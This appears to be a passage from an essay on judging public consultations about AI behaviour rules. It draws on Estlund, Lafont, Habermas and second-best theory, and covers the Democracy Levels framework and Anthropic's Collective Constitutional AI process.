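Campaign speeches, demonstrations and newspaper columns are a harder case, because money and prejudice can do more damage there. Estlund accepts that it would be good, on the whole, if everyone followed the norms of ideal deliberation in political argument. He objects that many people won't, yet the mirroring view gives each person the same duties however everyone else behaves. He compares the duties of civility to the duty to drive on the right in the United States, which lapses if most people are driving on the left. Similarly, a duty not to interrupt may lapse once everyone is interrupting.

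Estlund thinks that when the ordinary duty of civility lapses, a more permissive duty replaces it and serves the same purpose as well as it can. Similarly, a driver who finds everyone else driving on the left is still not free to drive wherever she likes. If the purpose of civility is to let reasons decide, and one side has already used power to skew the debate, the other side may use some power to counteract that.

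Suppose an AI company spends heavily on favorable research and advertising before the public debates one of its rules. If campaigners respond only with polite letters, the company keeps its advantage. Estlund would let them picket the company's offices or disrupt a promotional event, even though this takes the debate further from the ideal. He accepts that these tactics do not restore the ideal. Similarly, if a man held at gunpoint draws his own gun, the threat loses some of its force, but the two men are still not in an ideal speech situation.

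Estlund's argument develops one by the philosopher Herbert Marcuse, who defended intolerance towards dominant views as a way to weaken the dominant side. Estlund mainly wants to strengthen the other side. He limits the wider standard to people whose views are being denied a fair hearing. Their response must be proportionate, and they may not suppress a message so thoroughly that the public never hears it. He accepts that the tactics this standard allows can escalate a conflict, as civil disobedience can, and leaves people to judge when the risk is worth taking.

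The argument depends on correctly identifying the disadvantaged side. An AI company might say that hostile journalists have tilted the debate against it, and its critics that the company's money has tilted it the other way. If both are sincere, both will feel entitled to the wider standard. Estlund gives a principle for responding to a distortion but no way of measuring it, so his view is easiest to apply when the imbalance is obvious.

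His reasons for still accepting mirroring in formal politics help show when mirroring suits a consultation. He imagines a debate on farm subsidies in which farmers' groups have used campaign donations to win over many representatives. An opponent wants to play recordings of cash registers and mooing cattle whenever one of these representatives speaks. The assembly's rules forbid this, but she can play the recordings outside. Strict rules inside the assembly therefore restrict people less than they would if they applied everywhere. Formal meetings also have clear boundaries and take up little of anyone's life, and the public can watch the participants and punish bad behaviour.

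Some consultations on AI rules would lack these safeguards. If participants have to sign a confidentiality agreement and the company publishes only its own summary, a participant who thinks the briefing was slanted has nowhere else to complain. People chosen by lot don't risk losing a seat if they behave badly, and an anonymous company representative may not either. Estlund recommends strict civility in formal settings only when things have not gone too badly wrong. An organiser who wants participants to be civil during the sessions therefore has good reason to let them speak freely elsewhere.

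### Who controls the agenda

One deliberation can resemble the ideal more closely than another and still be less valuable. In an invented example, an AI company plans to put advertisements in its chatbot's answers and invites the public to discuss how the chatbot should label them. Some participants think there shouldn't be any advertisements, but the company has left that question off the agenda.

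Let z be how evenly the company and the participants share control of the agenda, from 0 to 1. Let x be how far participants keep to the agenda, where 1 means full restraint and 0 means that they challenge it openly. Suppose the value of the meeting is

V = xz + 0.5(1 − x)(1 − z).

The first term is the benefit of working in an orderly way through questions that people helped choose. The second is the benefit of challenging questions that somebody else chose. The second term has a weight of 0.5 because challenges take time and the company may ignore them.

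| Share of control (z) | Full restraint (x = 1) | Open challenge (x = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

When control is fully shared, restraint is best. At z = 0.2, where the company chooses nearly everything, restraint is worth 0.2 and open challenge is worth 0.4. The value changes with restraint at a rate of z − 0.5(1 − z), or 1.5z − 0.5, so a small increase in restraint lowers the value whenever z is below 1/3.

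If the value were (x + z)/2 instead, more restraint would always help. At z = 0.2, restraint would be worth 0.6 and open challenge 0.1. Under both formulas, the ideal meeting has shared control and full restraint, so someone who knew only what the ideal looked like could not tell which formula was right.

An evaluator who scored these meetings on x and z would rank them in the wrong order if the first formula is correct. The restrained meeting scores 1 on x and the meeting with open challenge scores 0, while both score 0.2 on z. The average, the straight-line distance, the geometric mean and the lowest score therefore all rank the restrained meeting first. Changing the weights in the average cannot correct this while restraint has a positive weight, because more restraint then always raises the average. V-Dem's formula for deliberative democracy includes a product, but its score never falls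 when deliberation increases.

The example shows an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the level of another. It does not illustrate Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem, which concerns several quantities that compete for limited resources and an optimum where their marginal values balance. The example has only two quantities, which need not be traded off against each other, and the best choice is at one extreme or the other.

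The switch at 1/3 also depends on the invented weight of 0.5. If challenging the agenda were worth only 0.1, restraint would be better unless z fell below about 0.09. If a challenge were worth as much as orderly work, the switch would come at z = 0.5. Two organisers could therefore accept the same formula and still disagree about a particular meeting because one thinks challenges mostly waste time.

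A defender of mirroring might object that keeping to a fixed agenda was never part of the ideal. Habermas's rules allow everyone to question any assertion and to introduce any other, so participants who challenge the agenda may resemble the ideal more closely. The objection is fair if the evaluator scores what participants are permitted to do. But many instruments score behaviour, and the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), for example, gives a compromise fewer points if it belongs on another agenda. The objection is also weaker for Estlund's hecklers, because ideal deliberators would not shout each other down.

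### The fallacy of approximation

In his later book *Utopophobia* (2019), Estlund makes a more general case that does not need the theorem. According to Hammerton and Patra's *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, he identifies a principle called "Superset". It holds that if a set of conditions is valuable when all of them are met, then meeting some of them plus another is always better than meeting only the first group. In symbols, if A and B are subsets of the valuable set S, and B contains everything in A and something else, then V(B) > V(A). The fallacy of approximation is to rank the available options this way merely because the full set is valuable.

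Hammerton and Patra adapt one of the book's examples. A doctor prescribes pill A for a serious heart condition and pill B for the debilitating side effects of pill A. The patient should ideally take both. If the pharmacy has run out of one of them, taking the other may be worse than taking neither, even though taking one pill is closer to the prescription than taking none.

The agenda example has the same structure if each condition is either fully met or not met at all. A meeting with both shared control and restraint is worth 1, a meeting with only one is worth 0, and a meeting with neither is worth 0.5. Superset implies that a meeting with only restraint is better than a meeting with neither, but here it is worse.

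This account covers many cases that the theorem does not, because the conditions don't have to be quantities or compete for resources. It is also easy to prove, since one counterexample refutes a principle about every valuable set, but one counterexample doesn't show how common others are. A patient with a sprained ankle and dry eyes should still use the eye drops if the pharmacy has run out of ankle rub. An organiser needs to know whether the conditions of a good consultation are more like the heart pills or more like the ankle rub and eye drops.

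### When resemblance is good evidence

Hammerton and Patra argue that philosophers have often used the theorem where it cannot apply. Their main example comes from the political theorist Robert Goodin, who imagines someone whose ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce. The dealer has none, but he has a new silver Ford and a one-year-old black Mercedes. The Ford matches the ideal in age and colour, yet the buyer may well prefer the Mercedes.

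The theorem assumes that value changes smoothly as each quantity changes, and a car's colour isn't that sort of quantity. Hammerton and Patra also deny that the Ford is clearly more like the Rolls-Royce, since the Mercedes is closer in luxury. They think the buyer who picks the Ford has misjudged the resemblance, so the example doesn't show that resemblance is a bad guide to value. They also criticise Goodin for thinking Lipsey and Lancaster had proved that the second-best option must differ from the best in every respect. His mistake is partly excusable, because Lipsey and Lancaster's own summary suggests this.

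They think Superset is too narrow as well as too broad to describe how people reason. Suppose a government adds $1,000 to a pension if the saver contributes at least $1,000, and nothing otherwise. Someone who can afford only $900 might mistakenly contribute it because it is close to the ideal amount. Superset doesn't cover this error, because $900 isn't a larger set of conditions than $800. A consultation can have a similar threshold. If a company has promised to respond only to proposals with at least 1,000 supporters, a proposal with 900 is very close to the target but has no influence.

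More importantly, sensible people rarely believe anything as sweeping as Superset, but treat resemblance to the ideal as a clue to value. Hammerton and Patra express the strength of this clue as α, the probability that ranking the options by resemblance gives the same order as ranking them by value. For plain gold coins from one foundry, weight determines the price and α is 1. For ordinary gold jewellery, α is lower because workmanship matters too, but a buyer who knows only the weights can still make a decent guess at which pieces are worth more. If the items include an 1837 sovereign and a bangle that belonged to Princess Diana, weight is almost useless as a guide.

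α is generally high when each feature adds value by itself and more of it is always better. By this standard, an organiser can be fairly confident about providing interpreters for participants who would otherwise understand nothing, because it is hard to think of a realistic defect elsewhere in the process that would make the interpreters harmful. She should be less confident about telling participants to stay calm or keep to the topic, because the value of restraint depends heavily on what everyone else is doing.

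Wiens also shows that the theorem applies only when one of an ideal theory's principles is not satisfied. Many philosophers have mistakenly thought it applies whenever the real world lacks some background condition that the theory assumes, such as citizens with a sense of justice. Busy or prejudiced participants therefore make the theorem apply to a consultation only if they prevent a condition of ideal deliberation, such as equal voice, from being met.

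Wiens thinks it would be very hard to prove that ideal principles in general will remain unsatisfied. This is easier to show for ideal deliberation, because even its defenders expect every real discussion to fall short. Wiens holds that people who still want to approximate an ideal must estimate what would happen if they tried, and compare that with the other feasible options. But anyone who has done this already knows which option is best, and its resemblance to the ideal gives them no further reason to choose it.

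In the later paper, Wiens narrows the theorem further by distinguishing a cap on one quantity from a skewed balance between two. If an assembly has enough facilitators for only four hours of small-group discussion, the discussion time is capped. The organiser may need to change the hours for briefings and plenary sessions, but she should still divide time between those two so that an extra minute of either is worth the same. If a sponsor instead insists on too many briefings relative to discussion, the balance is skewed, and the old rule for plenary sessions may no longer be right.

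Wiens illustrates the difference with an imaginary society whose value is the product of its equality (e), freedom (f) and security (s). The three trade off against each other according to f + e²s² = 1. The best society has freedom at about 0.67 and the other two at about 0.76. If equality cannot exceed 0.6, the best available society still has freedom at about 0.67, but security rises to about 0.96. Wiens considers this adjustment unsurprising.

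The example is a poor test, however, because equality and security appear in both equations only as a product. The extra security fully makes up for the lost equality, so the cap causes no loss. The same feature undermines his second example, in which the balance of freedom and security is wrong and he asks whether society should still keep the right balance of freedom and equality. In his model it can't, because the two conditions reduce to the same equation. His general point about caps still follows from the mathematics, but we can learn little from the model about how often a skewed balance would upset other conditions in practice.

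The choice of features also matters, because moving closer to the ideal on a given feature may not make the process better. Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, supposes that the ideal level of some feature is 7 but only levels below 6 are possible. The best of those might be 2. Similarly, seven briefing sessions might be ideal for an assembly that has time for only five. Cutting the last two sessions from the full course might leave out one side's case, so a short course of two balanced sessions could be better.

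Schwarz suggests that approximating the ideal works better for basic goods, which are valuable in themselves. If each basic good adds value separately and more of it is always better, the best achievable option is plausibly also the closest to the ideal in terms of those goods. In a consultation, the basic goods might be sound rules and a real say for the people affected, while briefing sessions and orderly behaviour are only means.

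Judging closeness by the goods a process achieves, rather than by its visible features, keeps approximation to the ideal as a standard but makes it harder to apply. Soundness can't be counted the way sessions and interruptions can. And if one process does better than another on one good but worse on a second, the evaluator must know how much each good matters to decide which process is closer to the ideal. That requires measuring closeness in value, the hard task that scoring visible features was supposed to avoid.

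Oba (2024), in *Is Approximation of an Ideal Defensible?*, argues that policymakers should approximate an ideal's features by default, unless they have evidence against doing so in a particular case. According to Oba, critics move between warning that approximation sometimes fails, which is true of every strategy and so unimportant, and warning that it fails often and in ways that are hard to avoid. Oba says the second warning would be important if true, but critics support it mostly with examples about cars, wine and pills, and offer few from public policy.

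Oba also thinks policymakers can deal with many interactions by treating the interacting features as a unit. The doctor would count the two heart pills as one treatment, and the organiser of the meeting on advertisements would give points for restraint only if participants also had some control of the agenda. This seems good advice for anyone designing a scorecard, but it works only for interactions that somebody has noticed. An organiser who has never thought about agenda control will not know to consider it when giving points for restraint.

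The defence also covers reforms that take many steps. If resemblance to the ideal is positively correlated with value (Oba imagines a correlation of 0.7), some steps will make things worse, but the series as a whole should make them better. A disappointing step may still teach people about the ideal or make the next reform easier. Judging every option afresh takes a lot of work and can produce policies that reverse each other.

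This argument is more persuasive for a company that consults the public each time it revises its behaviour rules than for one that consults once. The company that consults once gets the result of a single step, and people harmed by a bad rule gain little from what the organisers learned. Nobody has measured the correlation for consultations, so 0.7 is only an illustration.

Oba doubts that Estlund's alternative is distinct. In his later work, Estlund defends limits on campaign spending, which reduce the amount of political speech but offset the advantage of the rich. Oba replies that supporters of such limits are pursuing a different ideal, a fair share of political influence for everyone. Similarly, if lung patients are allowed to speak for longer after a tobacco company has paid for the briefing, an evaluator could record this as a departure from equal speaking time or as a step towards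 equal influence. Either way, she has to know what caused the inequality before she can tell whether extra time will correct it.

### Testing whether the effects add up

Experiments could show how often the features of a consultation interact. Researchers would need to vary two features in the same experiment. For the agenda example, they could randomly assign many small groups to one of four conditions. Participants would help choose the questions in half the groups, and the company would choose them all in the other half. Within each half, some facilitators would keep the discussion to the agenda and others would let people challenge it.

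The researchers would then compare the quality of the four sets of recommendations, using a measure they had chosen beforehand. The interaction is

(both features − restraint only) − (shared control only − neither feature).

It is 0 if the effects simply add together, as when the value is (x + z)/2. In the agenda example, it is (1 − 0) − (0 − 0.5) = 1.5.

An interaction between features threatens the mirroring view when it reverses a feature's effect, so that a feature that helps in one setting does harm in another. If two features each help somewhat less when the other is present, an organiser should still want both. A reversal is also easier to trust than the exact size of an interaction. If the quality scores only rank the recommendations, stretching some of the steps between scores can create or remove an interaction, but it cannot change which of two recommendations scores higher.

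Such experiments need many groups because members of a group influence each other, so researchers have to treat each group, not each person, as one observation. Detecting an interaction also takes about four times as many groups as detecting an average effect of the same size. This helps explain why studies of deliberation seldom establish whether interactions exist. The Uppsala experiment, for example, did not test self-written norms and mindfulness exercises separately, so it cannot show whether one changes the effect of the other. Niemeyer and colleagues' comparison of forums suggested an interaction between expected influence and the complexity of the issue, but the forums differed in many other ways.

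At least one experiment has varied two relevant features together. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012), Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker had groups of five discuss how to redistribute income, varying the number of women in each group and whether the group had to decide by majority or unanimously. Women generally had less voice and authority than men, but the gap disappeared in groups with few women that had to be unanimous and in groups with many women that decided by majority.

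So neither a unanimity rule nor a larger number of women was enough to ensure an equal voice, and the better decision rule depended on the mix of women and men in the group. An organiser who adopted unanimity because ideal deliberators aim at consensus might help the women in one group but not in another. The experiment measured equality of voice and does not establish which groups made better decisions.

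AI developers are well placed to run similar tests. An online platform like Stanford's, which manages small video discussions automatically, can hold hundreds of discussions on the same rule and assign them to different combinations of agenda and facilitation. The developer would have to let some groups challenge its agenda, and publish the results even if those groups wrote the better recommendations.

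## When a shortfall makes a process different in kind

Experiments like these could show how much a consultation loses when it lacks some feature of the ideal, but not whether it is still a deliberation. A rushed citizens' assembly and an excellent opinion poll could both get low closeness scores, even though the assembly is only a poor deliberation while the poll is arguably not one at all.

### Four ways of falling short

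Suppose an AI company wants to consult the public before writing a rule on whether its chatbot may imitate a user's dead relative by copying the style of old messages.

The company picks 100 people by lottery but can afford to bring them together for only three days instead of the planned four. They hear from six witnesses instead of eight. They still question the witnesses and argue with each other, so the assembly is only somewhat worse than planned. This is a shortfall of degree, and an evaluator can take a little off the score for information.

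To save more money, the company could move the discussion online, in groups of ten. In an hour-long meeting, each person has six minutes to speak, which is enough to make a point, hear an objection and answer it. In half an hour, each person has three minutes, and the discussion is hurried but still works. In ten minutes, each person has one minute, which is enough to state an opinion but not to respond to anyone else's. Somewhere between ten minutes and half an hour is a threshold below which talking has no advantage over filling in a form. An evaluator who gave the ten-minute meeting a sixth of the hour-long meeting's score would therefore be too generous. Only evidence can show where the threshold lies, and a good facilitator might lower it.

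A questionnaire to 20,000 users lacks something more basic, the exchange of reasons. A widow might write that she would give anything to hear from her husband again, and a psychologist might write that the imitation could prolong grief. But neither reads the other's answer, so neither can reply to it or reconsider in light of it. On most accounts, exchanging reasons is a constitutive feature of deliberation, which means that a process without it is not a deliberation, however well it scores otherwise. Sending the questionnaire to another 20,000 people would improve it as a survey but would not make it any more of a deliberation. The questionnaire might still be very useful to the company, since a process can do good without being a deliberation.

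The company could also hold a hearing in which a bereavement charity argues against the rule and an association of mourners who use such chatbots argues for it, before a panel of retired judges. The advocates are neither impartial nor open to persuasion, so they would do badly on most checklists of deliberative virtues. But each side has a strong motive to find the weak points in the other's case, and the judges may hear objections that a hundred polite strangers would have missed. The hearing is a substitute that serves the same purpose as impartial discussion, and on second-best reasoning it may even be the best option available. An evaluator should ask whether it served that purpose, for example whether the most serious objections were raised and answered, rather than how much it resembled an assembly. The hearing could still fail because recently bereaved teenagers have no association,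 so their views might never come up.

### The case for degree and the case for kind

If a process had to meet all of Habermas's conditions to count as a deliberation, no real process would qualify. The Daintree jury did not include everyone the road affected, and members of parliament argue under party discipline. Such a test would put a careful assembly in the same category as a phone-in poll, and a company that had greatly improved its consultation would get no credit for it.

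The line between kinds of process can also be hard to draw. A participant on a voting platform may read a reason in another participant's statement and change her mind because of it. But she can answer only by writing a statement of her own, which the other participant may never see. It seems arbitrary to insist that this either is or is not an exchange of reasons.

But treating everything as a matter of degree can mislead people. In the earlier example about dating advice for teenagers, the survey's average score was 0.60. If the company announced that its survey had come 60% of the way to an ideal deliberation, users would naturally assume that respondents had discussed the question with each other, when none of them had. The survey's high scores for inclusion and equal voice are accurate, but a good opinion poll could get the same scores, and a poll shows only what people currently think,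 not which opinions would survive an objection. Multiplying the scores instead of averaging them would not solve the problem, because the survey scored 0.2 rather than zero for reason-giving. Respondents had written down their reasons, even though no other respondent saw them.

The objection to strict tests is right about tests that require a process to meet the whole ideal to count as deliberation. It is much weaker against a test that requires only a little of a few features. If participants only need to be able to answer each other, most assemblies, juries and town meetings pass despite their faults. The voting platform remains a borderline case, and the evaluator can describe it as one.

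The features a process needs also depend on what its organisers claim for it. In *Is the Ideal of a Deliberative Democracy Coherent?*, the philosopher Lafont points out that "deliberative" and "democratic" are separate properties. A committee of ethicists could deliberate very well about whether a chatbot should imitate dead relatives without being democratic, while a vote of all the chatbot's users could be democratic even if none of them had discussed the question.

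Someone who values deliberation only for its correct answers may therefore prefer experts to the public. Lafont adds that this view threatens deliberation itself. It seems to require full information, which no real group has, so it is unclear why a real discussion should count for anything. She connects the two properties through a condition of mutual justifiability. The people bound by a decision must be able to see that it is right, and they must accept it for reasons, not just happen to agree.

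### Whether a small group can stand in for the public

Mutual justifiability is the basis for an objection to citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls, even those that would score almost perfectly. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, Lafont (2017) considers proposals to let such groups make binding decisions without a vote by everyone else. Supporters say that a random sample mirrors the population, and that information and discussion filter out its members' less considered opinions. Lafont argues that this filtering makes the sample less representative of the population's views.

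Before the members meet, their opinions match the public's, which is why pollsters can rely on samples. After they deliberate, their opinions on the question they are deciding often differ from the public's. The organisers want this to be possible, because otherwise an ordinary poll would do. But Lafont calls it usurpation to present the members' verdict as the voice of the people. She warns that they could become "the ultimate usurpers", because they look so much like everyone else that outsiders may not notice the difference in opinion.

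Supporters could drop the claim that these groups mirror the public and defend them only for the quality of their decisions. They would then have to explain why members should be a random sample of citizens, since organisers might get better decisions by adding foreigners, using experts, or excluding biased people, as courts do when selecting jurors. They would also struggle to explain why elections should let people vote without any filter.

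Supporters could instead rely on the claim that the assembly mirrors the public, and treat better decisions as a bonus. But suppose the assembly votes 60 to 40 to let the chatbot imitate the dead, and a user outside the assembly believes this dishonours the dead. She can accept that the 60 were ordinary people with no hidden agenda, but she also knows that the 40 heard the same evidence, voted the other way, and may share her values. Lafont concludes that outsiders have no general reason to think the majority decided as they themselves would have.

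She would still use such groups to start arguments. If many members came round to a minority's view after hearing the evidence, the minority can publicise this, which gives others a reason to look at the evidence again.

Defenders of assemblies reply that the realistic alternative is usually an ordinary poll or, for most AI behaviour rules, a decision by the company's employees. It is seldom a public that has thought the question through. James Fishkin, who developed the deliberative poll, accepts that it "leaves the rest of the population largely untouched" (quoted in Lafont), but he still thinks it gives good grounds for saying what the public would conclude after reflection. If somebody has to act on a majority opinion, defenders say, it should be the opinion of people who have considered the question. They add that organisers can publish the arguments that changed members' minds, so outsiders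 need not take the result on trust. Lafont answers that outsiders who check the arguments are trusting their own judgment and no longer the assembly's. That is true, but the assembly may have made it much easier for them to reach that judgment.

In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) argues that blind deference differs in kind from other deference, in reply to critics who think deference is a matter of degree. People defer blindly, in her sense, if they have no reason to expect the decision to match the one they would have made with the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly, but one who knows nothing about a technical question and follows a party that shares her values does not. Deference that isn't blind can be better or worse justified, but blind deference has no degrees.

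The political scientist Jane Mansbridge, as Lafont reads her, thinks deference is not blind if citizens authorised the deciding body and can withdraw its authority. Lafont answers that a people who authorise a dictator do not live in a democracy just because they can change their minds later.

Mansbridge's defence works less well for a company's assembly than for a government's, because users did not authorise the assembly and cannot dismiss it. However, they already defer to the company's employees, whose values they know even less about, so an assembly may well be an improvement. The organisers could also publish the members' votes, broken down by the views they held at the start. If most of the members who began with a user's objection ended up supporting the rule, she would have some reason to think that she would have done the same, and so would not be deferring blindly by Lafont's own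 definition.

Even with these improvements, the evaluator should report only what a sample of people concluded after discussion. No score for the assembly can support the claim that the public decided.

### Habermas's theory and the single event

Habermas (2020) accepts part of this objection in *Commentary on, Cristina Lafont, Democracy Without Shortcuts*. He agrees that small groups can reach better-informed views and lead the way for others. But he denies that a sample can replace the decision of the whole electorate, because shared convictions also have to hold a society together and each citizen's yes or no must count equally.

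Habermas places deliberation in a much larger process. Citizens argue in public, largely through the media, and form competing opinions. Their votes determine who sits in parliament, where the rules of procedure are meant to encourage deliberation. Courts and officials apply the laws, and citizens criticise the results and take their criticisms into the next election. Habermas thinks that what public opinion contributes becomes clear only when one reads the whole arrangement "like a flow chart". He thinks public debate should produce well-informed disagreement, so that each citizen can vote on good grounds, and he does not expect it to end in agreement.

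On this reading, the ideal speech situation is a set of conditions that people presuppose when they argue, not a plan for a meeting. Presupposing these conditions gives people a reason to object when they notice that the real ones fall short. Habermas rejected Cohen's mirroring view, arguing that any democratic procedure depends on surroundings it cannot regulate. Some theorists conclude that Habermas's theory is about a whole political culture, in which citizens expect powerful people and institutions to give reasons and keep challenging them when the reasons are poor. Even a well-run assembly could weaken that culture if a company used the assembly to declare a question closed.

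This limits what we can conclude from a score for one event. The assembly on dead relatives might score very well on every dimension while the company forbids its staff to criticise the rule and refuses to tell journalists how the feature works. A bad-tempered public meeting might score poorly but contribute more to public deliberation than the assembly, because it sets off months of argument among users, churches and newspapers, after which the company revises the rule.

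Scores for single events are still useful, because an organiser can improve only the part of the system that she controls. Habermas himself approved of the DQI. But an evaluator of the wider system needs other evidence, such as whether users know the rule exists, whether critics can get the information they need and whether the company answers them.

The system that produces AI behaviour rules also lacks elections, an important part of Habermas's flow chart, because users cannot vote a company's managers out. Public opinion can influence the rules only through regulators, customers and the press. A consultation's influence on the rule therefore matters more than it would if voters could correct the decision at the next election.

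### Power over the outcome

Influence is the hardest feature to classify. Lafont explains that people who argue about politics work out what is correct, as scientists do, but also decide what to impose on others who have an equal right to make the law. A discussion that cannot affect what people impose on each other seems to lack this second task, which is one argument for treating influence as constitutive.

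Discussions with no power over the decision are also easy to misuse. According to *Democracy without Shortcuts*, the Journal of Deliberative Democracy's guide to the debate about Lafont's work, most assemblies and similar groups are only consultative, and policymakers can cherry-pick their recommendations. A company that received fifteen recommendations could adopt the three it had already planned to follow, ignore the rest and describe the result as the public's rule.

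But people often deliberate without any power. If the staff of a hospice spent an evening arguing carefully about whether chatbots should imitate the dead, it would be odd to say they hadn't deliberated because the company that makes the chatbots never heard about it. Niemeyer and colleagues' results for the most complex issues suggest that power may even make a deliberation worse. Lafont objects to small groups specifically when they have the final say, so a test for deliberation that required decisive power would exclude the advisory groups she supports and admit those she considers illegitimate.

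It seems that people can deliberate without power over the outcome, but some of the claims companies make about deliberation require participants to have such power. The hospice staff deliberated, but they had no part in making the rule. A company can truthfully claim that participants had a say only if it at least considered their conclusions while it could still change the rule. To claim that they made the rule, it must have given up some of its freedom to reject what they decided.

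### The Democracy Levels framework

A company can give up that freedom in stages. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman et al., 2025) sets out six levels, L0 to L5, for how much power an authority has transferred to a democratic system. The levels are partly modelled on those for self-driving cars, in which control passes from the driver to the vehicle. From L1 upwards, each level adds a role for the democratic system.

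| Level | Role added | How the company would make the rule on dead relatives |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Employees write it. |
| L1 | Informing | An assembly makes recommendations, and employees interpret them as they like. |
| L2 | Specifying | The assembly writes the rule. It takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it under a procedure or criteria set beforehand. |
| L3 | Binding | The company cannot veto the assembly's rule if it is feasible, lawful and within the assembly's remit. |
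| L4 | Initiating | The company has committed itself to hold a binding assembly whenever a certain condition is met, such as a plan to release a new voice feature. |
| L5 | Metagovernance | Democratic bodies, which check each other, also decide when and how to hold such assemblies. |

To move from L1 to L2, the participants have to produce a text that the company can use as it stands, and the company has to settle its grounds for rejecting a text before it sees one. The company gives up its veto at L3, its choice of when to consult at L4 and its control of the procedure at L5.

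Ovadya and colleagues apply the levels to Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, in which a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for a model. They say the project is arguably an example of L1. Anthropic removed duplicate principles and changed some of the wording before it trained a research model on them. The project could have reached L2 if Anthropic had decided in advance how it would make these changes and on what grounds it would accept or reject the results. The same process could have reached L3 with a binding commitment to adopt the principles.

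A company can be at different levels for different decisions. Meta's Oversight Board, a body that reviews the company's moderation of its social networks, regularly makes binding decisions about individual posts, which is L4. Its broader policy advice isn't binding, so it is L1. Ovadya and colleagues also note that Meta did not design the Board to represent the public. Meta did intend its Community Forums on AI to be representative, but they only inform the company's decisions, so they are also at L1.

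The levels measure only power, so the quality of the process has to be assessed separately. Ovadya and colleagues list 13 dimensions in three groups. Six cover the quality of the process, including representation, information and deliberation, three cover the company's ability to hand over a decision and stick to the result, and four cover public trust. An evaluator answers questions about each dimension on a "system card" and then judges how much power the process should have. If the process is poor, a higher level can do harm by committing the company to a bad decision.

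A high level doesn't guarantee that anybody deliberated. Ovadya and colleagues define a democratic process by a kind of equality among participants at an essential stage, so an election counts as one. If the company promised to obey a vote of all its users on imitating dead relatives, it would reach L3 even if none of them had discussed the question.

The level also doesn't measure how important the decision is. The company could hold L4 assemblies on how its chatbot greets users and decide everything else at L0. Participants' actual influence may also differ from the formal level. A company at L1 that follows every recommendation gives participants more influence than one at L2 that regularly uses its veto.

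The framework leaves open which decisions deserve a higher level. Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case is stronger when a decision affects third parties, when they cannot easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost. The rule on dead relatives may well qualify. A daughter who dislikes the idea can avoid using the feature, but she can't stop her brother from making a chatbot that talks like their father.

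### What to check before reporting a score

An evaluator can check for four features before reporting how close a process came to the ideal deliberation. Each has to be present only to a small degree, because the score can reflect how fully the process achieved it.

| Minimum feature | What the process resembles without it |
|---|---|
| Some of the people the rule affects take part, or others speak for them | An expert review |
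| Participants learn each other's reasons and can answer them | A survey |
| Participants can disagree without fear of punishment | A display of loyalty |
| The organiser has not fixed the conclusion beforehand | A publicity event |

If a required feature is missing, the evaluator should say what kind of process took place and judge it by that kind's standards. For the survey on dating advice, she would report the quality of the sample and the wording of the questions, and would not publish the closeness score of 0.60. If the company then sent each respondent several opposing answers, invited replies and passed the replies on, the survey would meet the requirement for an exchange of reasons, and a closeness score would make sense even if it was low. For the hearing with advocates, the evaluator should name the substitute and explain its intended purpose.

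Theorists would dispute parts of this list. Lafont's distinction implies that experts can genuinely deliberate among themselves, so participation by the people affected is required only for democratic deliberation. Sanders and Young would accept the exchange of reasons as a requirement only if a story or an angry speech could count as giving a reason. Estlund would probably object to ranking a substitute below a deliberation when the surrounding debate is badly distorted. People who read Habermas as a theorist of political culture would say that a single event can pass every check and still show little about whether a society deliberates.

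The sharpest disagreement is about power, which is missing from the list because a group can deliberate without it. An evaluator should therefore report the process's democracy level and what the company did with the results next to any closeness score. L2 is a reasonable minimum for claiming that participants helped make a rule, because below that level the company can ignore their text without giving reasons. For Lafont, claiming that the public made the rule would also require the rest of the public to hear the reasons for it and have a real chance to contest them.

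## Evidence from AI developers' consultations

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a detailed account of a consultation about how their models should behave. About 1,000 people took part in each, working alone online, and the company decided what to do with the results. Anthropic's participants voted on general principles, while OpenAI's compared possible replies to specific requests.

### Turning votes into a constitution

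In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the American public to help choose rules for a chatbot. Claude's constitution was then a list of 58 principles that Anthropic's employees had compiled. During training, one model used such principles to judge which of two replies was better, and Anthropic trained Claude on those judgments. The new project, Collective Constitutional AI, tested whether a list written by the public could be used in the same way.

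*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a consultation in which participants used a modified version of Polis to agree with, disagree with or pass on statements. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements for others to vote on. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of which came from Anthropic's existing principles. The 1,002 participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

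The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements alone, under criteria it had agreed with Anthropic, and kept only 275. It removed duplicates, nonsense and abuse, and anything it considered technically impossible or more about the product's capabilities than about values. For example, it removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything.

To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers used software that sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted. They then gave each statement a score for "group-aware consensus":

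score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

A statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other, so 90% and 50% agreement gave a score of 0.45. Multiplying the shares kept a large group from outvoting a small one. The cut-off turned out to be 0.723, which a statement could reach with, for example, about 85% support in both groups, or the support of everyone in one group and 72% of the other. Passing on a statement lowered its score as much as disagreeing with it.

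Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, because they thought training was more likely to work with a similar list. That is a sensible engineering reason, but the resulting cut-off decided which of the public's rules were included, and it was not based on any view about how much agreement a rule should have. The median statement scored 0.70, so many were close to the cut-off. A typical statement also received at most about 140 votes. If those votes were evenly split between the two groups, a statement with a true score of 0.72 could easily have scored anywhere from 0.62 to 0.82, so chance probably decided some of the close cases.

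The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for the model. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Anthropic (2023) published the finished document, which has 75 principles, alongside its own. About half the concepts in the two documents overlap. The public's version puts more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and more of its principles describe behavior to adopt than behavior to avoid.

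### What the trained model did

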